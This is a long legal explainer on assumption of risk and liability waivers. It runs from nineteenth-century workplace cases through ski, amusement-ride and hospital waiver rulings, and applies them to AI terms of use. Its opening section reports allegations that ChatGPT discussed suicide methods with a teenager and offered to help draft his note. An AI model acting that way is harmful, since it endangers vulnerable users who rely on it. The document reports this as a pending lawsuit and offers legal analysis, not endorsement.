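# Assumption of Risk and AI: Can Users Consent Away Harms from AI Systems?

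## What is assumption of risk, and how much of it survives?

Assumption of risk is a rule of injury law under which a person who knowingly and freely accepts a danger loses some or all of the right to compensation if it harms them. American courts developed the rule in the nineteenth century in disputes between workers and employers, and later applied it to amusement parks, ball games and ski slopes. Its written form is the waiver, a contract term in which a person agrees in advance not to hold another liable. Companies that offer AI systems now put similar language in their terms of use, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has relied on it in court after a user's death.

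The user was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in 2025. His family sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and offered to help him write a note. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

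In its November 2025 response, OpenAI called the death a tragedy, denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and said the chatbot had pointed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also cited its terms of use, which bar people under 18 without a parent's consent, forbid use for self-harm and contain a liability waiver, according to Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide*. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* quoted the most relevant phrase, that people use ChatGPT "at your sole risk". The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting a teenager for using ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to behave.

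No verdict has settled the matter. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the Raine case with other suits, 13 in all (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August the court was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

In its answer, OpenAI argues that the chatbot did not cause the death, that Adam broke the rules, that he had plenty of warnings, and that he used the service at his own risk. Only the last is assumption of risk in the strict sense, and the others do not depend on it.

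### What each side has to prove

Most injury suits rest on negligence. The injured person, the plaintiff, must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it by acting carelessly, and that the breach caused real damage. Under strict product liability, the seller of a defective product pays for the harm it causes even without proof of carelessness. The two are closer when the complaint is about a product's design rather than one badly made unit, because the question is then whether the maker should have sold it in that form at all. In *Assumption of Risk*, the law professor Stephen Sugarman (1997) treats such claims as largely a matter of negligence. The Raines pleaded both negligence and product liability.

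An AI service may have more than one company behind it. The developer builds the model, and the deployer offers it to users in a service. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. A bank that uses another company's model for its website's chatbot is only a deployer.

Once a plaintiff has made out a case, the defendant can raise defences. In 2022 the law professor Amy Stein, in *Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, examined how this one might work against people whom AI products injure. The defendant has to prove that the plaintiff

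1. knew the facts that made the situation dangerous,
2. knew that it was dangerous,
3. appreciated the nature and extent of the danger, and
4. voluntarily exposed themselves to it.

The test is subjective. It depends on what this plaintiff understood, whereas ordinary carelessness depends on what a reasonable person would have done. This makes the third element hard to meet, because someone can know that a chatbot makes mistakes without knowing how serious a particular mistake could be.

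### The three forms

Express assumption of risk is an agreement, normally a waiver that the person signs or clicks. The court considers the document, what it covers, and whether public policy allows its enforcement. Even an enforceable waiver often excuses only ordinary negligence, leaving the defendant liable for gross negligence, an extreme departure from ordinary care.

Primary assumption of risk requires no document. It covers an activity's inherent risks, which nobody can remove without changing the activity itself, such as a skier's risk of falling on an icy patch. A defendant owes participants no duty to protect them from these risks, so a negligence claim fails at its first step. Strictly speaking, this means the rule is not a defence, although many judges still treat it as one. The knowledge requirement is looser here too. Amy Stein notes that it can be enough if the risk was common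 knowledge or would have been obvious to a reasonable person in the plaintiff's position. Defendants remain liable for injuries caused by intentional or reckless conduct beyond what the activity ordinarily involves.

In secondary assumption of risk, the defendant owed a duty and breached it, and the plaintiff saw the resulting danger and went ahead anyway. An example is a tenant who keeps using a staircase that the landlord has carelessly left broken. Lawyers also distinguish reasonable from unreasonable choices. In a standard illustration, one man runs into a burning building to rescue a child, and another runs in to fetch a favourite hat. Courts still disagree about whether the rescuer should lose his claim, because barring it would punish conduct the law wants to encourage.

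### From the workplace to comparative fault

Most scholars date the American rule to *Farwell v. Boston and Worcester Railroad* (1842). Nicholas Farwell, an engine driver, lost a hand when his train derailed because another railroad employee had mishandled a switch. Massachusetts's highest court ruled that the railroad owed him nothing. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw reasoned from the contract that a man who takes a dangerous job accepts its ordinary dangers, including careless co-workers, and that his wages already include extra pay for accepting them.

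The idea soon spread beyond employment. *Assuming the Risk*, a study of ski accidents by Feldman and Alison Stein (2010), traces it through the early American treatises. Francis Hilliard's 1859 book applied it to servants who knew of a defect and stayed in the job. By 1878, Francis Wharton was stating it as a general principle for anyone who intelligently submits to a legitimate risk.

*Lamson v. American Axe & Tool Co.* (1900) shows how harsh the workplace version could be. Lamson worked at an axe factory, below a rack from which a hatchet could fall. When he complained, the superintendent told him in substance that he could use the rack or leave. He kept working there, and a hatchet fell and injured him. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, denied him any recovery, writing that Lamson understood the danger better than anyone and "stayed, and took the risk."

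Three of the four elements are hard to dispute on those facts, since Lamson saw the rack, thought it dangerous and said so. The harder question is the fourth, voluntariness, because he had to accept the rack or lose his wages. Holmes considered that a voluntary choice, but legislatures came to disagree. Between 1911 and 1948 every state adopted workers' compensation, which gives injured employees set payments without proof of fault, and in return they generally give up the right to sue their employer. Assumption of risk was not a defence under that system. Railroad workers kept the right to sue under a federal statute, and Congress abolished the defence for them in 1939. Four years later, in a railroad case, Justice Felix Frankfurter complained that "assumption of risk" had begun as a literary expression and, through lazy repetition, become a legal formula with contradictory meanings.

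Lawmakers dropped the rule because workers had no tolerable way to refuse the risk, even though men like Lamson often knew the hazards of a factory floor better than the owner did. Courts today give the same reason, unequal bargaining power, when they decline to enforce waivers between employers and employees.

The rule lasted longer outside the workplace. In 1929 Benjamin Cardozo, then chief judge of New York's highest court, rejected the claim of a young man who had broken his kneecap on "the Flopper", a Coney Island ride whose moving belt threw people off their feet. Cardozo wrote that anyone could see what the ride did, and that the timid could stay at home. After the Second World War, judges grew less willing to make injured people bear their own losses. Feldman and Stein connect the change to the spread of liability insurance and to a growing view of accidents as a problem for society.

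The biggest reduction in the defence came from a change to a related rule, contributory negligence, which denied any compensation to plaintiffs whose own carelessness contributed to their injury. Since the 1960s nearly all states have replaced it with comparative fault, which reduces compensation by the plaintiff's share of the blame. By Amy Stein's count, only four states and the District of Columbia still applied the old rule in January 2022. Walking into a known danger without good reason is a kind of carelessness, so it made little sense for secondary assumption of risk to bar that plaintiff's claim entirely when someone who failed to notice the danger would only have their compensation reduced. Most states therefore folded the secondary form into comparative fault. They left express waivers and the primary form largely alone, and from the mid-1980s opinion in courts and law schools moved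 back towards individual responsibility.

### What the difference is worth

In a hypothetical case, a home-repair chatbot gives a user wrong instructions for wiring a heater, and the resulting fire causes a $100,000 loss. A jury finds the deployer careless and assigns it 70 percent of the blame, with the other 30 percent going to the user, who smelled burning and left the heater on.

| Rule the court applies | User recovers | Reason |
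|---|---|---|
| Comparative fault | $70,000 | The loss less the user's 30 percent |
| Valid waiver covering the deployer's negligence | $0 | The user gave up the claim beforehand |
| Primary assumption of risk | $0 | The deployer owed no duty as to this danger |
| Secondary assumption of risk, where it is still a complete bar | $0 | The user knew of the danger and went ahead |

The jury's 70/30 split matters only in the first row. With a valid waiver, the user would get nothing even if the deployer were 99 percent to blame. If the deployer was grossly negligent, a court would usually refuse to enforce the waiver, and the user would recover the $70,000. If the jury instead put 60 percent of the blame on the user, the award would be $40,000 in a state that apportions damages at any level of fault, and nothing in the many states that bar recovery by plaintiffs who are more to blame than the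 defendant.

In this example, the primary form is the one that deserves suspicion. It applies only if a court decides that bad wiring advice is inherent in using such a chatbot. If a careful deployer could have blocked the advice, the danger came from the deployer's carelessness, and the user gets $70,000. The outcome therefore depends on how the judge describes the risk, which is a question about the product and has very little to do with what the user agreed to.

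Amy Stein reports that in strict product liability suits, courts generally do not hold a plaintiff's failure to discover a defect against them, but do allow a limited assumption-of-risk defence. Many require that the plaintiff's decision to keep using the product was unreasonable. Under that rule, a user who never suspected the wiring instructions were wrong would be in a good position, unlike one who suspected it and continued anyway.

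### How many states keep it

Amy Stein's 2022 count gives the overall picture:

- 48 of the 50 states recognise assumption of risk in some form. Massachusetts and Connecticut have abolished it by statute.
- Eleven jurisdictions keep all three forms and treat the defence as separate from the plaintiff's own carelessness.
- More than half of the states have rejected part of the doctrine, and for most of them that part is the secondary form alone.
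- At least 46 states allow express waivers. Louisiana, Montana and Virginia do not, and Rhode Island's position is unclear.

She concludes that the doctrine is "alive and well" in most of the country, which seems right for waivers and primary assumption of risk. But the numbers are less reliable than they look. The waiver count comes from a law firm's chart that was current in January 2022, while the figures of 11 and 48 come from another firm's 2015 survey, so part of the count was seven years old when it appeared.

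Some entries also depend on what counts as keeping the rule. Massachusetts is on the abolished list, but its highest court enforced a waiver against an injured school cheerleader in 2002, in a decision Stein cites. The state abolished the implied defence, not the waiver. She lists Texas among the large states where both the express and the primary forms bar recovery, but the 1999 Texas opinion behind that entry recognises only the express form. An inherent-risk rule applies to activities such as horse riding only through a separate statute. A single court ruling or statute can change a state's classification, so anyone who needs the rule for a particular state in 2026 should check that state's current law instead of relying on a national tally.

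### The case for dropping the name

Several scholars think the phrase "assumption of risk" does harm. Fleming James argued in articles from 1952 and 1968 that, except for express agreements, it should not be a separate doctrine. He considered the primary form a confusing way of saying that the defendant had no duty, and the secondary form a kind of contributory negligence.

Sugarman took the argument further by comparing two cases. A plastic surgeon tells a patient that she might carelessly botch his nose. He says he trusts her and will take the chance, and she botches it. He wins his malpractice suit even though he accepted the risk. The young man on the Flopper also accepted a risk, but he rightly loses. Acceptance of the risk therefore can't explain the different outcomes. For Sugarman, the cases differ because the surgeon was negligent and the amusement park was not.

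Sugarman finds the same pattern elsewhere. Judges like to say that a baseball spectator hit by a foul ball in an unscreened seat loses her case because she accepted the risk, but a five-year-old who has never heard of foul balls loses too. The better explanation is that the stadium screened the most dangerous seats and had no good reason to screen the rest. Similarly, the buyer of a convertible who is hurt when it rolls over cannot complain that it lacked a metal roof, because that does not make a convertible defective. In each case Sugarman would have the judge say that there was no breach, no duty, or no causation. Where both sides were at fault, he would apply comparative negligence and sometimes make the defendant pay in full.

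Much of this is convincing. In the heater example, a judge who dropped the words "assumption of risk" from the primary row would still have to decide whether the deployer owed a duty. The label adds nothing to that decision, and it can distract from it by drawing attention to the victim's willingness to take a risk when the issue is the company's conduct. But courts that keep the defence separate point out that it depends on what the plaintiff actually knew, while comparative fault does not. The law professor Kenneth Simons would keep it for the few cases in which the victim truly prefers the risky option. Amy Stein wants to keep it for AI too, but to use it sparingly and rebuild it on the model of informed consent in medicine. Feldman and Stein found that ski resorts and their insurers, which had a financial interest in the defence, lobbied state legislatures to write it into statute.

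Even Sugarman accepts that a patient who signs a waiver of the right to sue, in a state where such waivers are valid, loses a suit he would otherwise have won. He objects to treating consent to a danger as consent to bear the cost. As he says of the nose example, "I assumed the physical risk, but not the financial risk." The words "at your sole risk" could be a warning that ChatGPT may be wrong, which would leave the right to sue intact, or an agreement to give up that right. OpenAI's filing in the Raine case also invokes a clause limiting its liability, which is much closer to a waiver.

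## When does taking part in a dangerous sport excuse its organiser?

Under primary assumption of risk, a person can lose the right to compensation without signing or clicking anything, if the danger that hurt them was inherent in the activity. American judges worked out which dangers count as inherent, mostly in cases about accidents on amusement rides, playing fields and ski slopes.

### The Flopper and the mechanical horses

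*Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co* (1929), decided by the Court of Appeals of New York, concerned the Flopper, a Coney Island ride that threw people off their feet. James Murphy had won before a jury, complaining that the belt jerked suddenly, ran too fast and had no proper railing. Judge Cardozo found little evidence of a jerk and thought it hardly mattered, since the worst it could do was make Murphy fall, and falling was the point of the ride. Murphy's party had watched other people tumble before they got on. When a lawyer asked the woman he later married whether she had expected a fall, she answered, "I took a chance." The court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial.

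Cardozo's rule is narrower than his remark that the timid could stay at home. A participant accepts the dangers of a sport "so far as they are obvious and necessary". He would have decided differently if the danger had been hidden, if it had been so serious that visitors would assume somebody had taken precautions against it, or if accidents had been so common that the ride was too dangerous to continue unchanged. But some 250,000 people a year visited the Flopper, and a nurse at the park's emergency hospital remembered injuries, none of them broken bones.

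Murphy also testified that he had landed on bare wood where there should have been padding. Cardozo agreed that missing padding would be a non-obvious defect, but Murphy's lawyers had not based their case on it.

Later that year the same court, with Cardozo concurring, upheld awards to riders who had fallen from mechanical horses. Falling was part of the Flopper's attraction, but in *Reinzi v. Tilyou* the judges wrote that being thrown off the horses "was not a part of the sport". The riders had seen others stay on safely, and they depended on the owner to provide adequate supports.

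### Why California stopped asking about consent

Cardozo based his decision on the maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, meaning that a willing person suffers no legal wrong. Sixty-three years later, in *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), the Supreme Court of California reached a similar result without relying on the plaintiff's willingness.

At half time of a Super Bowl party in 1987, Kendra Knight and Michael Jewett played touch football with other guests on a dirt lot, men and women together, with a child-sized ball. Jewett ran into Knight, and she told him not to play so rough or she would have to stop playing. On the next play he knocked her down and stepped on her hand. After three operations failed, a surgeon amputated her little finger.

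The court held that it did not matter that Knight had objected to the rough play minutes before her injury. Her objection would have given her a good argument if the case had depended on consent. But one player is liable to another only for injuring them intentionally or for recklessness "totally outside the range of the ordinary activity" of the sport. Jewett had been careless at most, so he had breached no duty and Knight lost without a trial.

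Justice Ronald George gave several reasons for looking at the defendant's duty instead of the plaintiff's state of mind. Drivers know that other drivers are sometimes negligent, but nobody thinks they have agreed to go uncompensated after a crash. Under a consent test, two defendants who did the same thing could also be treated differently, depending on what their victims knew. And because a plaintiff can nearly always dispute what she understood, few cases would end before trial.

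Whether a ski resort owes a skier a duty does not depend on what the skier knew, which can lead to odd-looking results. A complete novice who has never heard of moguls, the bumps that form on a run, cannot recover damages from the resort after falling on one. An expert who knows that the resort has neglected its towropes in the past can still recover damages if a neglected rope injures her.

Only three of the seven justices signed George's opinion, though a fourth agreed with its analysis and a majority later adopted it. Justice Joyce Kennard, dissenting, thought the court had abolished a defence while claiming to interpret it, and doubted that judges could say what is ordinary in a game as loose as touch football. When a lawyer asked one of the players whether Jewett had done anything out of the normal, the player asked, in effect, whose normal the lawyer meant.

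### From football to bumper cars

The Supreme Court of California extended the rule beyond sport in *Nalwa v. Cedar Fair* (2012). Nalwa was riding in a bumper car that her son was steering when other cars hit it from the front and then from behind. She fractured her wrist bracing against the dashboard. A lower appeal court had let her sue, partly because it considered bumper cars "too benign" to be a sport.

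The high court reversed that decision. It held that the rule covers any physical recreation with a risk that can't be eliminated without altering the activity's fundamental nature. The majority wrote that low-speed collisions are "the whole point" of bumper cars. Nalwa had argued that head-on collisions were a separate and avoidable danger, since the park forbade them and Cedar Fair ran the cars in only one direction at its four other parks. The majority saw no principled way to distinguish collisions by angle, and refused to turn a company's voluntary precautions into legal duties.

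But under the court's ruling, an operator could still be liable for failing to provide seat belts, working bumpers or suitable speed control. Roller coaster operators are still held to a much stricter standard, because their riders hand over all control. The majority also tied the rule to recreation, which it called voluntary in a way that work and daily transport are not. That limit matters for AI systems people need for their jobs.

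### The test on a ski slope

In California, a judge now works through roughly these questions:

1. What is the activity? The rule applies to sport and active recreation, and does not reach ordinary driving or medical treatment.
2. Is the danger inherent? It is if removing it would change the basic character of the activity.
3. Did the defendant increase the danger? An organiser may leave inherent risks alone but must take reasonable care not to add to them.
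4. Was the conduct reckless or intentional? A defendant who goes far enough beyond what the sport ordinarily involves is liable whatever the sport's risks.

The answer depends on who the defendant is. A fellow player's ordinary carelessness, such as a careless elbow in basketball, usually counts as one of the sport's inherent risks. The Supreme Court of California gave coaches similar protection in 2003, in the case of a student who broke her neck diving into a shallow racing pool. She said her coach had promised that she would not have to dive, then insisted that she do it. The court sent the case back for a decision on whether the coach had been reckless. A ski resort has no such general excuse for carelessness, as the table shows.

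| Injury | Does the claim survive in California? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A skier falls on a mogul | No | Moguls are part of the challenge of skiing |
| A badly maintained towrope injures a skier | Yes | The resort added a danger that skiing does not require |
| One skier carelessly runs into another | Not against the other skier, unless he was reckless | Careless collisions are a risk of the sport |
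| A skier hits a poorly padded lift tower | No, according to a 1995 appeal decision | The court treated hitting a tower as an inherent risk |

The third row follows *Cheong v. Antablin*, in which the Supreme Court of California applied the football rule to skiers. The fourth row is the hardest to defend.

### Protecting the sport or protecting the business?

Courts justify the rule by saying that a duty to remove inherent dangers would change an activity or end it. One of the appeal judges in the *Nalwa* case asked, if bumper cars were slowed enough to prevent every sprained wrist, "who would want to ride a tapper car at an amusement park?" The Supreme Court of California added that the rule protects clubs and volunteer groups, which may have no paid staff and little money for insurance.

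Horton, in *Extreme Sports and Assumption of Risk* (2004), points out that the doctrine amounts to a subsidy, since it protects some conduct that courts would otherwise call unreasonable. That may be justified for basketball, where the exercise and competition that make the game worthwhile also cause the injuries. It is harder to justify for professional motocross, where the danger itself attracts many participants and half the riders had broken bones or concussions by the middle of one season.

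The law professor Edmund Ursin and his co-author John Carter raise a more basic objection in *Clarifying Duty* (2008), where they call inherent risk an "empty vessel". They accept that the California court had a worked-out policy for players, who make split-second choices in the heat of a game. But they criticise lower courts for then giving businesses the same result simply by declaring a risk inherent, without stating any criteria and often without letting a jury decide.

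In the lift-tower decision, one of their examples, a skier at Mammoth Mountain lost control and hit a metal tower that, he said, the resort had not padded properly. The appeal court held that colliding with towers is an inherent risk of skiing. It also held that poor padding had not increased the risk, because nothing required the resort to pad its towers at all. The court was right if the danger is defined as hitting a tower, because a ski lift needs towers. But the resort could have reduced the danger of hitting a bare metal tower without changing the skiing.

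Golf cases have raised similar problems. In 1995 a California appeal court let a golfer sue a course that had removed a tree sheltering players from stray balls. Five years later another appeal court rejected a claim by a player hit by a ball that had bounced off a wooden yardage marker, partly because 20 to 25 percent of American courses used the same kind of marker system. That figure is evidence of common practice, but it is very little evidence of whether golf needs hard markers.

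Ursin and Carter would drop the phrase and hold facility owners to ordinary reasonable care. Judges could still end weak cases early by ruling that no reasonable jury could find carelessness, as with the mogul. They argue that resorts and equipment makers, unlike players, make design and maintenance decisions in advance, respond to the threat of liability, and can spread the cost of accidents across their customers. They also doubt that liability would close many businesses. In a 2007 case about waivers, California's high court asked for evidence of such an effect from seven states with stricter rules, and the defendants, including the city of Santa Barbara, conceded that they had found none. In 1993 Wisconsin's highest court applied ordinary negligence even to players in recreational team contact sports, and told juries to consider a game's rules and customs. The state's legislature later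 overrode that decision for amateur team contact sports, where a player is now liable only for reckless or intentional injury.

Kennard cited this criticism in her dissent in the bumper-car case. The majority answered that judges can consult earlier cases, published material and the parties' evidence, and that a question can be difficult without being beyond their competence. That is a fair but partial answer. Judges can also rely on the majority's own definition rather than intuition alone, and a judge who applied it strictly might well decide the lift-tower case the other way.

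The reply is weaker on the protection of careless businesses. Cedar Fair ran one-way bumper cars at its four other parks, so a duty to do the same here would hardly have ended the activity. The court had a sensible reason for not treating a company's extra precautions as the legal minimum, since that would discourage companies from taking them. But it never weighed the burden of the one-way layout against the injuries it might have prevented. Nalwa could easily have lost anyway. Kennard noted that only one of about 300,000 riders that year suffered a fracture, so a jury might have found no negligence.

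### When legislatures write the list

Many states have settled part of the question by statute. The ski industry lobbied for such laws, and some of them openly mention skiing's importance to the state's economy. Feldman and Stein cite industry figures of 60.5 million visits, 53 deaths and 41 serious injuries at American resorts in the 2007–08 season. They add that most of the available data comes from the industry.

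Vermont passed the first of these laws, and it closely follows Cardozo's wording that anyone who takes part in a sport accepts its dangers so far as they are obvious and necessary. Colorado's Ski Safety Act is much more specific, listing inherent dangers that include changing weather, snow conditions, rocks, trees, steep terrain, and collisions with lift towers or other skiers. Among other duties, operators must still post signs, mark the difficulty of trails, put lights on moving snow-grooming machines, and mark and pad man-made obstacles that skiers could not readily see from 100 feet away. The list of dangers does not limit operators' liability for accidents caused by lifts.

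People can still dispute what a long list covers. After an avalanche killed a skier on an open run at Winter Park, Colorado's highest court held in 2016, over a dissent, that the words about snow conditions covered avalanches.

Most states have a comparable law for horse riding. Colorado's covers a horse's tendency to behave in ways that hurt people and its unpredictable reactions to noise or sudden movement. A stable is still liable if it

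- supplied a saddle or other gear that it knew or should have known was faulty,
- provided the horse without making a reasonable effort to find out whether the rider could manage it,
- knew of a hidden danger on its land and put up no conspicuous warning sign, or
- injured the rider intentionally or through wilful disregard for safety.

The second of these goes further than the Flopper and bumper-car decisions, because the stable has to find out something about the particular customer before it can rely on the risks of the activity as a defence.

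The ski laws have not had the effect on lawsuits that the industry hoped for. Feldman and Stein compared decisions in three states and found that resorts did best in California, the only one without a ski statute. Injured skiers won about as often as they lost in Vermont and did particularly well in Colorado. Feldman and Stein acknowledge that the data is imperfect, and the states differ in other ways. But a plausible reason is that a skier in Colorado can point to a written duty that the resort broke, while a skier in California must first persuade a judge that the danger was not simply part of skiing.

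## When does a signed waiver hold up?

A ski resort does not need a signature to avoid paying for a fall on a mogul, because that is an inherent risk of skiing. It needs one for the neglected towrope. A waiver matters mainly when the business itself was careless, and a court will usually ask four questions before letting it end a lawsuit:

1. Did the injured person agree to it?
2. Is the wording clear enough to cover the business's own negligence?
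3. Does it cover this particular injury?
4. Does public policy forbid it anyway?

States differ most on public policy, and many waivers that pass the other questions fail there.

### Agreement, wording and reach

It is usually easy to show that someone agreed to a waiver. Gregory Hanks took four children snowtubing at Powder Ridge, a Connecticut ski area, in February 2003. He read the release, and so did his 12-year-old son, who told him not to sign it. Hanks signed anyway because he thought the terms were too outrageous for any court to enforce. His foot then caught between his tube and the man-made bank of the run, and he needed several operations. In *Hanks v. Powder Ridge Restaurant Corporation* (2005), the Connecticut Supreme Court held that his private belief about the form did not matter, because an ordinary reader would have understood it.

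In 2003, the court let another customer of the same resort sue. Her release mentioned "inherent and other risks" but not negligence, so a reasonable person could have thought she was giving up only claims about the sport's own dangers. Hanks's form used the word "negligence" three times in capitals. It also listed missing warnings and inadequate safety devices, which are dangers that a careful operator can prevent. Requiring this clarity puts little burden on a business, which only has to add a few words.

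The Colorado Supreme Court's *Jones v. Dressel* (1981) shows how broadly a clearly worded waiver can apply. William Jones was 17 when he signed up with a skydiving company in 1973. Eleven months later, he was seriously hurt when its plane crashed just after takeoff, before he could jump. He argued that he had released claims about parachuting, not about flying, but the contract expressly covered injuries aboard the company's aircraft. A minor can back out of a contract on reaching 18, but Jones had confirmed this one by using the company's services after his birthday. In a later case before the Colorado Supreme Court, a lower court had read a hunting release just as broadly, holding that its coverage of the use of animals during a guided hunt included riding a mule.

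### The hospital that failed on every count

Hugo Tunkl entered the University of California's Los Angeles hospital in June 1956. As a condition of admission, the hospital required him to release it from liability for its employees' negligence, provided it had chosen them with care. Tunkl was in great pain, under sedation and probably unable to read when he signed, yet a jury found that he knew or should have known what the release meant. The remaining question was whether the release violated public policy, which the California Supreme Court took up in *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963).

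The court said no formula could define the public interest. It instead described the kind of transaction in which a waiver fails, which has some or all of these features:

1. The business is of a type that people generally think suitable for public regulation.
2. It performs a service of great importance to the public, often a practical necessity for some people.
3. It offers the service to anyone who asks, or at least to anyone who meets set standards.
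4. Because the service is essential, the business has a decisive bargaining advantage over the people who seek it.
5. It uses that advantage to impose a standard-form waiver, and gives customers no option to pay a reasonable extra fee for protection against negligence.
6. The transaction puts the customer, or the customer's property, under the seller's control and at the mercy of the seller's carelessness.

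The hospital had all six. The state regulated it, and its patients badly needed its skills. It chose patients from the general public, though only those who suited its research. A sick person could hardly negotiate terms or compare hospitals, and as the court put it, "The admission room of a hospital contains no bargaining table". Once admitted, the patient was completely under the staff's control.

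As a fallback, the hospital argued that a charity patient, at least, should be able to sign away his claim. The court replied that the duty of care does not depend on what a patient pays. The hospital also argued that a waiver could cover its employees' negligence even if it could not cover its own. A corporation does everything through its employees, so that exception would have left patients with almost no claims.

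The judges' underlying objection was that such a patient does not really accept the risk voluntarily. Lamson, who had to work under the hatchet rack or lose his job, was in much the same position. Stein gives a more recent example from July 2020, when North Carolina's bar examiners told applicants that by taking the exam they assumed all risk of catching COVID-19. People who accepted similar terms to attend a political rally could have stayed at home, but applicants who skipped the exam would have had to delay becoming lawyers. Stein considered the force of such waivers unclear.

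Many other states have borrowed the six factors, and they are an obvious test for an AI company's terms of use, but their results are hard to predict. California courts have used them to strike down waivers by landlords, banks, day-care providers and car repair shops, while enforcing waivers for gyms, motor races, scuba diving and a hypnotism show. They also struck down a waiver for renting a boat berth, though mooring a boat hardly seems more of a necessity than exercise.

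### Parachutes and snow tubes

The Colorado Supreme Court enforced Jones's skydiving waiver. It considers whether the business owes a duty to the public, what kind of service the business provides, whether the parties made the contract fairly, and whether the wording is clear. The court reasoned that skydiving isn't a necessity, so the company had no decisive bargaining advantage over its customers, and no evidence showed that Jones couldn't have gone elsewhere.

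The contract also had an unusual clause that let customers keep the right to sue if they paid an extra $50. Someone had crossed out that clause on Jones's copy, and he said he had never been given the choice. The court found no evidence that the company would have turned him away if he had insisted on it. It added that a take-it-or-leave-it printed form does not by itself make a contract unfair.

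The argument for enforcing such waivers rests partly on freedom, since adults choose these activities, can refuse them, and may value the danger itself. Horton describes the motocross rider Travis Pastrana, who had broken more than thirty bones by his eighteenth birthday and said that every injury had been worth it. Operators and some judges also say that without waivers, legal bills would make popular activities expensive or end them. The Connecticut judges refused to enforce recreational waivers but acknowledged that most states do.

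Pastrana's choices are a good reason to let people accept the dangers of motocross. They are a much weaker reason to excuse negligence, because the risk of a plane crash on takeoff is not part of skydiving's appeal. A customer who gives up a negligence claim gets at most a lower price in return. The most persuasive part of Jones's contract is therefore the option to keep that claim for $50, and Hanks had no such option.

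The Vermont Supreme Court rejected the freedom argument for skiing in *Dalury v. S-K-I, Ltd* (1995). Robert Dalury had signed a release when he bought a season pass, then hit a metal pole in a lift queue. The resort argued that skiing isn't a necessity, so its ticket terms were a private matter. The court agreed that the release was clear but refused to enforce it. It reasoned that the public had an interest because thousands of people bought tickets every day at the resort's invitation. Only the resort could inspect its slopes, train its staff, and insure against its own negligence by spreading the cost across all its customers. A waiver would remove an important incentive to do these things well, and leave skiers with risks they had "no ability or right to control".

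The resort also pointed to Vermont's statute on the inherent risks of sport as evidence that the state wanted to protect ski areas. The court answered that the statute did not support this argument because a resort's own negligence is not an inherent or necessary part of skiing.

The Connecticut Supreme Court followed Vermont in Hanks's case, by four votes to three. Powder Ridge had invited families with no experience, supplied the tubes and designed the run. Customers learned about the waiver only when they arrived, often with excited children. The court conceded that Hanks could have walked away, and the dissenters thought he could have gone snowtubing somewhere else. But he had no way of judging which run was safest, so being free to go elsewhere protected him less than it might seem. The majority added that when an injured person cannot sue, health insurers and taxpayers pay much of the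 cost.

The best evidence on cost comes from the California Supreme Court's *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), in which the defendants admitted they had no data on closures. The court did its own counts. The Bally gym chain, which had predicted disaster, was running 36 clubs in New York and seven in Virginia, two states where waivers of negligence were already void. Virginia also had about one recreational programme for every 16,500 children with mental disabilities, against one for every 18,000 in California. These figures are good evidence against mass closures, but they are little help in judging whether gym members in New York pay more or whether small operators never opened.

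### Why gross negligence escapes

The Santa Barbara case arose from the 2002 death of Katie Janeway, a 14-year-old with epilepsy and cerebral palsy. Her mother had signed a release so that Katie could attend the city's summer camp (whether a parent can sign away a child's own claim is a separate question), and had warned that Katie's seizures often happened in water. On the day she died, Katie had a mild seizure while waiting to enter the pool area. The counsellor assigned to her watched her for about 45 minutes, decided the seizure had passed, and let her swim. Later, the counsellor looked away for no more than 15 seconds as Katie swam towards the side, and Katie drowned.

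The court held that a release generally cannot cover gross negligence, which in California also includes a lack of even slight care. This rule depends on how bad the conduct was, not on the six factors, which concern the service and the customer's bargaining position. The judges reasoned that a business free of liability even for gross negligence would have no obligation to meet a minimal standard of care, whether it ran a hospital or a go-kart track.

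Most states have a similar rule, although appeal courts in Florida, Illinois, New Hampshire and Pennsylvania had let waivers cover gross negligence in motor racing. The main objection is that the line between ordinary and gross negligence is vague, so any injured customer can plead gross negligence and force a trial. The California judges answered that many of the state's statutes had long used the same standard without causing that problem, and that a judge can still dismiss a weak claim early. Katie's case gives the objection some support. An experienced aide watching a child with a known condition made a misjudgement and then had a brief lapse, and the high court did not decide whether that was gross negligence.

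Connecticut does not recognise gross negligence as separate from ordinary negligence. A waiver there would therefore have excused everything short of recklessness, which gave the state's judges one more reason not to enforce Hanks's waiver at all.

### Limits set by statute

Some legislatures have passed laws that void certain waivers. In 1961 New York's highest court enforced a gym's waiver against a member who had slipped and fallen. In 1976 the legislature responded with a law that voids any agreement excusing the operator of a pool, gym, place of amusement or recreation, or similar establishment from liability for negligence, if the operator charges a fee. New York judges have applied it to car racing, skiing, horse riding, parachuting lessons, tennis and a mechanical bull in a bar. If the Flopper were still running at Coney Island, its owner could not use a waiver to excuse missing padding.

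Hawaii passed a law in 1997 that makes recreation providers liable for ordinary as well as gross negligence. Virginia courts have reached a similar result without a statute by refusing since 1890 to enforce any advance release for personal injury.

A Utah law protected ski resorts from claims about inherent risks so that they could afford insurance. The state's high court inferred from this law, by three votes to two, that a resort could not take that protection and then use waivers to avoid the negligence claims it was supposed to insure against, according to the ABA Journal's *Injured Utah Skiers Can Sue, Despite Waivers*.

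A waiver can also fail because the business broke a safety law. Ty Whitehead suffered a brain injury when his bicycle hit a deep pothole on a charity training ride in Oakland. He had signed a release that covered negligence by public bodies, but in May 2025 the California Supreme Court held in *Whitehead v. City of Oakland* that the release could not excuse the city from its statutory duty to keep roads safe. The opinion quotes a 2024 ski resort case in which Colorado's high court adopted the same rule. Skiers who sign a lift pass therefore do not waive the resort's detailed duties under Colorado's Ski Safety Act.

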